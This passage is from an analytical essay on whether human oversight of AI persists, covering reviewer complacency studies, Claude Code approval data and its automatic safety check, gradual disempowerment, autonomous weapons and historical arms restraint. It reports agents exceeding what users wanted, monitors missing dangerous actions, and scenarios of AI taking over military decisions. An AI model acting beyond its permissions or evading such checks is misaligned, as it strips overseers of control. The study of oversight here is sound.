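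Better AI can even make the final decisions worse, at least in theory. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a person who can either follow the AI or make an effort that guarantees the right answer. Suppose the person finds the effort worthwhile only when the AI has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the AI is 80 percent likely to be right, the person makes the effort and is always right. If the AI is 95 percent likely to be right, the person follows it and is wrong 5 percent of the time.

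Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job. They had to choose applicants only on mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international test of adult skills. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one of three AIs, and the recruiters knew roughly how accurate theirs was. The results below cover the last 32 applications, after a practice phase, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

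| AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, which is good evidence that people put in less effort when the AI is better. The evidence that they also decide worse is weak. The difference between 75 and 74 percent could easily be chance. A second measure, which also counted how confident the recruiters were, favoured the group with the weaker AI, but only with borderline statistical significance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking".

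Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the recruiters' mistake was to overrule the AI too often. The AI with 85 percent accuracy would have done much better alone than the recruiters did with it, and even the recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong overruled it about 15 percent of the time. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in effort. If he is right, the recruiters' attention drifted, but a firm would have made better choices by removing them.

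### The missing juniors

A firm can also lose its future reviewers. Catalini and colleagues, who expect cheap automation to outrun costly human review, call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, and those are the tasks firms automate first. In their model, expertise *H* changes over time by

δ*E*ᵞ(*M* + σ*V*)¹⁻ᵞ − *dH*

Here *E* is time spent on education, *M* is practice on real work, and *V* is practice in simulations, which counts for a fraction σ as much as practice on real work. The exponent γ measures how much theory matters compared with practice, δ is the speed of learning, and *d* is the rate at which expertise fades.

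Suppose theory and practice matter equally (γ = ½), trainees have no simulations, and automation cuts practice by 90 percent. Expertise then eventually falls to about 32 percent of its old level, but if 5 percent of expertise fades each year, about 73 percent is left after ten years. The firm could go a long time without noticing, especially if its AI rarely makes serious mistakes. Simulations could make up for the lost practice, but if they are half as useful as real work, a trainee who loses 18 hours of practice a week needs 36 hours of simulation.

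When senior staff correct the AI, their corrections become training data, so good reviewers help make themselves unnecessary. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". An expert who refuses to correct the AI gains little, because somebody else with similar knowledge will probably do it for the pay. Catalini and colleagues also cite evidence that demand for entry-level workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI.

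### How closely people supervise coding agents

Some of the most detailed data on how people supervise AI agents come from Anthropic, which sells an agent called Claude Code. Anthropic benefits when customers trust the agent with longer tasks, so its figures warrant some caution.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work the agent does on its own) compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and intervening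 when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In 17 percent of them, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in another 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

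The trend in the longest turns looks more like a gradual loss of oversight than a deliberate switch. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth and didn't jump with each new model, so people may have been giving the same AI more freedom as they got used to it. The typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds.

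In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so a separate AI check now decides which actions may go ahead unless the customer has chosen another setting (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users had been approving 97 percent of permission requests. The change at first covered individual and team plans, while large companies still had to opt in. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes), but these customers chose to adopt it, so some of them may have been getting more done anyway.

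A customer who never touched the settings could stop approving actions without anyone at the firm deciding to. Anthropic, however, made the change deliberately and publicly. The many firms that moved at once gained no advantage over each other. Customers' gradual loss of oversight can therefore begin with a supplier's decision, which gives others a chance to object.

Anthropic's other data don't show a steady shift from augmentation to automation. Its Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into these two categories. The augmentation share fell to just below half in August 2025 and returned to just above half that November. But the index counts a conversation as augmentation if the person uses it to learn or to refine a result, so it measures how people talk to Claude, not whether they approve its actions.

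### Is watching better than approving?

If people approve nearly everything, ending the approvals may do no harm. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, changing one ordinary request in each session into a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode stopped 937 (89 percent). The testers did worse as they got tired, catching about 17 percent early in a session but only 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

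The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, or 89.6 percent instead of 89.0. Such inattentive review hardly justifies the delay. But the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and engineers protecting their own company's data might be more careful.

Anthropic was more open about the drawback for careful reviewers in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The post reports that auto mode's check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In August, the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

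Interruption also depends on someone watching, and on the action being slow or reversible. In the February study, only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is 800 in every 100,000. Nobody is watching an agent that runs overnight while its user sleeps. Auto mode can prevent more accidents than habitual approval, but mostly because software has replaced the human approver, not because a person is watching more closely.

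A better arrangement would save people's attention for the cases that need it. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 percent of requests for individual actions, so they seem to think about the plans. They could also review the actions that the automatic check blocks. In the earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, or about 40 in 10,000, which is few enough for a person to read properly. The firm would then review under 1 percent of actions instead of all of them, yet its people might have more control over the decisions that matter.

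### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP.

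If AI replaces human work, companies and governments no longer need people's labor, and people have less influence over them because they have less money to spend and strikes lose their force. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens. The loss of economic influence then spreads to politics and culture, as companies that profit from replacing people use the money to influence laws and public opinion. People might stay rich while their share of economic power shrinks, or they might be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems outbid them. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

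This account relies largely on competition, not only on drift. Companies that keep strict human oversight fall behind, and those who resist the competitive pressure are eventually replaced by those who don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore still rely on something like premises 1 and 4, but their argument doesn't require a first defector or a single decisive contest.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their account includes only feedback loops that make things worse. People also resist, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of oversight less likely.

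Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but doubt that this would be enough. Jedlička's objection is strong where people lose their jobs to AI, because layoffs give them a reason to organise. It is weaker where reviewers keep their jobs but gradually become less attentive. The textile workers could break machines and the screenwriters could negotiate a contract, but people have no obvious occasion to protest when the share of approved requests rises slowly.

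*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such outcomes are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. They probably could in many cases, but lost expertise would be harder to fix, because the loss can take a decade to show and the expertise can take as long to rebuild.

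The same post argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett similarly argues that few people regret the aristocracy's loss of power during the industrial revolution. But that power went to other people. A balance among AI-augmented humans has failed if people no longer make the decisions, even if AI would make them well.

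David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, predicted in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people would lose influence gradually, perhaps until AI runs much of the military, and that a coup or another quick seizure of power would probably follow. The gradual loss would make such a seizure easier because fewer people would be in a position to notice it or refuse to take part.

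## Military systems: from approving each strike to supervising and beyond

Armed forces are the hardest test of the instability argument. An army that takes too long to decide may lose a war, which is a far greater loss than the customers a freight broker may lose by keeping its human reviewers. No court can make a hostile state keep people in its own decisions. Armed forces also have long experience with weapons that fire by themselves.

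### Defences that fire by themselves

Suppose a warship's radar first detects a low-flying missile as it comes over the horizon, 27 kilometres away. The missile arrives in about 90 seconds if it flies at just under the speed of sound, and in under 30 seconds at three times the speed of sound. In that time the crew has to notice the missile, identify it and fire, and the ship's interceptor has to reach it.

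Since 1980, US Navy ships have carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a last defence against missiles. It can hit a missile only in about the last 1.5 kilometres of its flight, which the missile covers in five seconds. Once a sailor has switched Phalanx to automatic, it finds, tracks and shoots at targets by itself. Aegis controls the longer-range missiles on American cruisers and destroyers. In its most automatic mode, it fires at anything that matches rules the captain has chosen, unless someone orders it to hold.

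The crew is on the loop in these modes, but a supervisor can do very little in five seconds. The captain makes the important decisions earlier, when choosing the rules and judging whether the situation is dangerous enough to turn on the automatic mode. These decisions are much like the limits a company can set in advance for its cyber defences.

People don't always make better decisions when they have more time. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire.

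A similar mistake happened in Iraq in 2003 with the Patriot, an American ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the US Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. They thought waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the system would have reclassified it once its flight path changed.

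Ten days later a Patriot missile shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes what went wrong. After the first shooting, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby as a safeguard. When a false missile track appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once.

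Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in that war were against friendly aircraft. A person approved the shot at the Tornado but relied on the system's classification, while nobody meant to fire at the F/A-18. Neither approving nor supervising helped when the crew couldn't tell the system was wrong. American forces kept using the Patriot anyway, because the alternative was to let ballistic missiles land.

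### What the American rule requires

The main American rule on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

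The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a Department of Defense summary, but it doesn't require a person in the loop. A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where to release a weapon, how long it may search and what it may attack, and then not intervene. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

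The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases, such as Phalanx, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers and the unclear terms. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, so the review had blocked none in its first seven years. The requirement may have discouraged some proposals, but that is hard to check.

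The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some American military leaders think the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The reason they give for preparing is premise 4 of the instability argument, that rivals can answer a defector only by copying it.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. By contrast, a draft law that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished five days later would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selects targets. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the Arms Control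 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and that the office responsible for testing them faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

Pentagon funding is moving towards autonomy. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for 2027, 240 times as much. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). But the command's mission statement is mostly about building cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers, and people can control unmanned weapons remotely, so it could spend most of its budget on augmentation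 despite its name.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that Israel's army allegedly used in Gaza to identify members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Six intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and handled dozens a day. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and knew that about one in ten was wrong.

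The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The army and the officers can't both be right about how people used the system, and nobody outside the army has been able to inspect it. The officers spoke anonymously, but all six agreed on the main points.

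If the officers' account is accurate, human review added almost nothing, because checking whether the target was a man could catch only the mistakes in which Lavender had marked a woman. If the error rate they described applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would have been wrong, and the check would have left nearly all of those on the list.

The officers described pressure from commanders for more targets, and enemy speed doesn't explain why each approval took only 20 seconds. Many of the targets were at home, and fifty approvals at that pace take only 17 minutes. Fifty analysts working 40 hours a week could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names and finished in a little over nine weeks. This is the same kind of drift that turns human review in offices into a formality, with much worse consequences. It gives little support to the claim that an army has to remove people from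 its decisions or lose.

### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine best shows how a capable enemy affects human control of weapons. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Most of these drones need a continuous link to a pilot. A strike by a small drone usually takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

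Both armies jam these links. A drone is most likely to lose contact as it descends towards its target, because hills and buildings block the signal and jammers are nearby. Engineers therefore moved the last part of the guidance onto the drone. The pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks onto its image, and the drone flies the last few hundred metres even if the link fails.

In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These are rough estimates, not trial results. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would cut the number of drones an army needs per hit from about seven to one or two. If each flight takes four people, the work per hit falls from about 27 person-flights to about five. The army gets all of this gain while a person still chooses every target.

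Software can also coordinate several drones. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used small swarms more than a hundred times, usually with one drone to look for the enemy and two to drop bombs. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated with each other to set the timing of the strike. The unit needed three people for a mission that would otherwise have taken nine.

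| Drone | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary remote-controlled drone | Keeps it stable | Route, target and strike |
| Drone with final guidance | Follows the chosen target to impact | Route, target and strike |
| Small swarm | Divides the work and times the attack | Target and launch |
| Russia's V2U, according to Ukrainian intelligence | Finds, selects and attacks | Launch and search area |

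Only the last of these takes people out of the choice of target. Just Security dates the V2U's first reported use to February 2025 and describes a drone that can find and attack a target without an operator. There is conflicting evidence about how autonomous it is. CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The V2U may be able to find and attack targets without an operator, but not reliably. Either way, it has not visibly changed the war.

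Pilots can also keep control of a drone despite radio jamming if it is connected by cable. Russia and Ukraine now fly many drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable often limits the drone's range to 10 or 20 kilometres, adds weight and can snag on trees, so it suits attacks near the front better than deep raids. For a deep raid, people can choose the targets beforehand, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it attacked Russian airfields with drones that could finish the attack on their own after losing contact.

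Choosing targets beforehand works well for a parked bomber, but less well for anything that moves. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 300 square kilometres. If the swarm searches the whole circle and attacks every tank it finds, the person who approved the attack on the formation hasn't really chosen those tanks. The Senate committee's draft has the same problem, because nobody can supervise or stop a drone that has lost contact. A timer that ends the search after ten minutes would limit the damage but wouldn't restore supervision.

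### A supplier that refused

Companies might also restrain armies by refusing to sell them AI for certain uses. Anthropic tried this in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, the company had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Hegseth told the department in January that its AI contracts had to permit "any lawful use". In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused.

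In March Hegseth declared Claude a risk to the department's supply chain, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons, while Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could make military operations fail. Anthropic estimated its lost business at billions of dollars.

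The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. That ruling still left the department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, warning that companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case.

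The dispute shows that a supplier's restraint is weak protection when the customer can buy elsewhere. In the language of the games, the government also lowered the payoff from restraint, so the next company will expect refusal to be expensive. If the August ruling survives, it will limit that expense but will not replace the lost contract. The dispute does not show that the Pentagon wanted Claude to choose targets by itself. The department may mainly have wanted to decide that without asking a company.

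### Does speed force people out?

Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, argues in *I, Warbot* (2021) that machines will outfight people in tactical combat because they decide faster, and that an army that insists on human control will be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Other writers call the result "hyperwar", fighting that moves too fast for people to follow. Scharre fears this could happen and compares it with the flash crash on the American stock market. An automatic pause in trading gave traders time to recover from the crash, but a "flash war" would have no exchange to halt it.

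How much time an army saves by removing human approval of strikes depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to find a target, 2 to approve the strike and 10 for the weapon to arrive. Removing approval cuts the total from 32 minutes to 30. If AI finds the target in one minute, removing approval cuts the total from 13 minutes to 11. That is a larger share of the total, but distance, ammunition or a better hiding place could still outweigh it. Waiting for approval is fatal in missile defence and close air combat, where the whole contest may last seconds, but not in attacks on bridges, depots and headquarters, which allow much more time.

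Commanders have their own reasons to keep control. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later helped revise the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, argues that armies don't want unpredictable weapons, which may miss the enemy or hit their own side. Just Security reports that the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, could carry out a whole mission by itself, but that in 2023 an operator still had to approve each attack. Israel's Harpy, which finds and destroys radars without a person choosing each one, dates from the early 1990s. In the three decades since, it has not led other armies to remove people from most of their decisions, though a radar that is switched on is much easier to recognise than a soldier.

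An accident with an autonomous weapon can harm its user more than missing a target would. US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a June letter to the Pentagon that such a weapon might hit American troops, or cause an incident that led an ally to withdraw access to its bases and airspace. An enemy might also trick a weapon into causing such an incident. An army that depends on foreign bases could lose more from one incident like this than it gains from many faster strikes.

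Two automated forces facing each other are riskier still. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued in the journal Survival in 2017 that their interaction would be unpredictable, because enemies don't test their weapons together. Suppose each side's system assesses 500 objects a day along a border and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. Together they raise a false alarm every ten days on average. If each system fires without human approval and the other fires back, they exchange fire every ten days. If people on both sides catch 95 percent of the false alarms, that drops to once every 200 days. But people can catch that many only if they stay calm and have time to think, which gets less likely as the other side's weapons get faster.

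Altmann and Sauer accept that speed puts pressure on armies to remove people from decisions, and see this as a reason for agreed limits. Horowitz adds that fear of losing quickly may tempt a government to strike first. Advice from AI might not make governments more cautious. In 2026 Payne had three leading AI models play the leaders of nuclear states in simulated crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No real lives were at stake and the games were built around a crisis, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real governments would do so. The result is still a good reason to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

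Premise 3 requires only one government willing to accept these drawbacks. A government that expects to lose anyway has little reason to worry about access to foreign bases. A country short of soldiers may accept more mistakes to use fewer people per drone.

### Who has won by removing people?

So far, apparently nobody has upset a military balance by taking people out of the loop. Automatic defences come closest, since a ship without them might sink within a minute. But many navies have them, and a captain who turns on Phalanx still decides where the ship goes and whom it attacks. Israel was far stronger than Hamas before it used Lavender. In Ukraine, both armies copied each other's drones within months, and the front line has moved slowly. Azerbaijan won a war quickly in 2020 with the help of armed drones, but people flew most of them and chose their targets. Its advantage came from having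 the drones, and Armenia could have fought better with more drones of its own without taking anyone out of the loop.

CSIS expects more from the software that connects drones, sensors and commanders, and predicts that the first country to build such a system for autonomous warfare will hold an advantage comparable to that of the first country with nuclear weapons. Its own evidence from Ukraine suggests otherwise. Ukraine began building its system, Delta, in 2016, and Russian military writers regard it as a clear Ukrainian advantage. But Russia has since been building its own versions, and Delta's lead has not decided the war. Delta mainly helps people see the battlefield and make decisions, so any advantage it gives comes from augmenting people.

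This record is weak evidence about the future, because no army has yet removed people from most of its targeting and fought a strong opponent that kept them. If one does, its rivals may be able to do the same very quickly. A weapon like the Altius needs a person's approval partly because its makers and users chose to require it, and they could drop that requirement by changing the software and the orders. The first army to switch would therefore have to win within days, before its enemy switched too. That makes domination harder, but it also means that two armies could remove people from their decisions in the first week of a war, even if both had kept them there for years in peacetime.

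## Technologies that were given up, and whether that lasted

Premise 5 of the instability argument is that voluntary restraint fails, so only enforceable limits can hold. Game theory describes the conditions under which a selfish actor would hold back, and history gives some idea of how often they occur. States have promised to do without poison gas, landmines and most missile defences, all of which they knew how to make. Some of these promises lasted for decades, but a promise about submarines lasted only weeks once a war began.

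### What counts as giving something up

Many of the technologies that people have declined to build were no great loss. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists dozens of them, including nuclear-powered aircraft, which were dangerous and very expensive, and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which would have been too big for almost any target. Other technologies were only delayed. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody tried hard to turn it into a drug until 1939.

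In a true renunciation, an actor can make and afford a technology, expects to gain from using it, and still holds back for longer than testing or preparation would explain. Holding back out of fear of how rivals would respond also counts, because premise 5 is about whether restraint can last without an enforcer. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, defines its cases more narrowly. It counts only those where the actor held back because of harm that would not directly affect it, which would exclude an army that feared retaliation.

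When a technology is given up, it is often hard to tell who was tempted to use it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks at vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, which could have been worth billions or even trillions of dollars to the world. But the vaccine makers might have earned little of that, so they may not have given up much. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

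### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's return from guns to swords, the most famous case of giving up a technology, is probably largely a myth. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that Japan had adopted firearms on a huge scale by the late 1500s and then went back to swords for more than 200 years. Perrin hoped the example would encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons.

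Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, accept most of this account and call Japan's restriction on guns one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, ordered gunsmiths to move to Nagahama and paid them whether or not they made guns. Production there fell until it alternated between a few dozen large guns one year and 250 to 300 small ones the next. At that rate, a century's output would have armed about 3 percent of Japan's half a million samurai. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannons were more than 200 years old.

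Japanese historians reject Perrin's claim. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) shows that ordinary villagers owned guns throughout the period, mainly for hunting and for protecting crops from animals. A group of mountain villages with 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. New guns came from Sakai as well as Nagahama. Sakai's gunsmiths made 3,883 in 1653, although their output later fell sharply.

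Perrin was right that the shoguns restricted gun-making. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that they ended it on purpose and that peace alone doesn't explain the decline. But the shoguns had already defeated their rivals at home and faced no serious threat from abroad, so they gave up very little. They also kept their own guns while making it harder for regional lords to get more. A dominant actor was limiting everyone else, which is nearly the opposite of voluntary restraint among equals. England, which did have a strong rival, dropped its limits when war came. Henry VIII restricted gun ownership to the rich in 1523, then opened it to every male aged 16 or over when England went to war with France 20 years later.

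### Gas and germs

Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control works best when it is both desirable and feasible. It is desirable if states find a weapon more horrible than useful. It is feasible if the rule is clear, armies can obey it in practice, states can see whether others obey, and only a few states have to agree.

In 1899 European states banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters near Ypres in Belgium, and argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Within months Britain used gas too. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War but had little effect on the outcome, because armies quickly learned to protect their troops.

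The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but not its production, and included no inspections. Many states reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first. In the Second World War the main powers each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but almost none of them used it in battle. Restraint is favoured in a repeated game under the conditions they faced, since a first use would probably not have decided the war and the victim could have retaliated with gas within days.

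The belief that kept Germany from using gas was partly false. Germany had developed nerve agents that its enemies lacked, but one of its leading chemists told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. If Germany had known about its lead, it might have acted differently.

Most armies that have used gas since 1925 faced opponents who couldn't respond in kind. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan in China, Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq against Iran in the 1980s. Syria used it against its own people before and after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that bans possession and allows inspections. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denied. Still, the ban led the states that had declared stockpiles under the convention to destroy all of them by 2023.

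The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further by banning development and possession from the start, but it had no inspectors. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty while secretly building a much larger programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes presented as civilian research centres. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Russia's president admitted it in 1992.

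The Soviet Union broke the treaty on a vast scale for 17 years, and other governments couldn't prove it. The programme didn't give it a decisive advantage, and the United States did not restart its own. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. This counts against premise 4, that rivals have to copy a defector.

### Submarines that had to surface

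Under the law of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy merchant ship only after stopping it, checking its papers and cargo, and bringing the crew to safety. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 applied the same rules to submarines, and Germany accepted them.

A submarine that obeyed the rules had to surface, where a merchant ship could ram it or fire on it. It also had no room for another ship's crew. The rules therefore let navies keep their submarines but required them to give up stealth, the submarine's main advantage.

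On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rules. That evening one of them sank a passenger liner without warning, apparently by mistake. Britain armed its merchant ships and had them report submarines by radio, which made surfacing even more dangerous for submarines. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several types of merchant ship, and it soon dropped most of the remaining limits. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

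Breaches of the 1936 protocol on submarine warfare went largely unpunished. After World War II, the Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but they didn't base his sentence on it, partly because the British and American navies had done similar things.

Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban on submarines might have lasted longer, because states find it easier to follow "never" than "only in certain circumstances". They make the same point about bombing. Early in the war Germany and Britain mostly avoided bombing each other's cities, but aircraft could legally attack targets nearby. German bombers then hit central London by mistake, Britain retaliated, and the restraint collapsed.

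### Lasers and missile defence

In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. At least one Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale, but no army is known to have adopted one as standard equipment since. The ban still allows armies to dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily or shoot them, so they give up very little by obeying it.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted a technology with more potential value, defenses against nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to defend no more than two sites, and later reduced this to one. A country that could block the other's missiles might have been tempted to strike first, and the other would probably have built more missiles to get through. Satellites made large radars and launch sites easy to see. In the 1980s the United States discovered a Soviet radar in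 Siberia that broke the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years. The United States announced in 2001 that it would withdraw, and left the next year, because it was worried about missiles from North Korea and Iran, which were not parties to the treaty. The restraint was probably only partly a true renunciation, since the missile defences of the 1970s worked badly and an enemy could overwhelm them. But the way the treaty ended is a bad sign for a world with many AI-augmented actors, since an agreement between two rivals can fail because of a third that never signed it.

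### Mines, cluster bombs and the states that left

Antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close, can kill civilians decades after a war ends. In 1997, after a six-year campaign by charities and other groups, 122 countries signed a treaty banning them. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, which had destroyed more than 53 million mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

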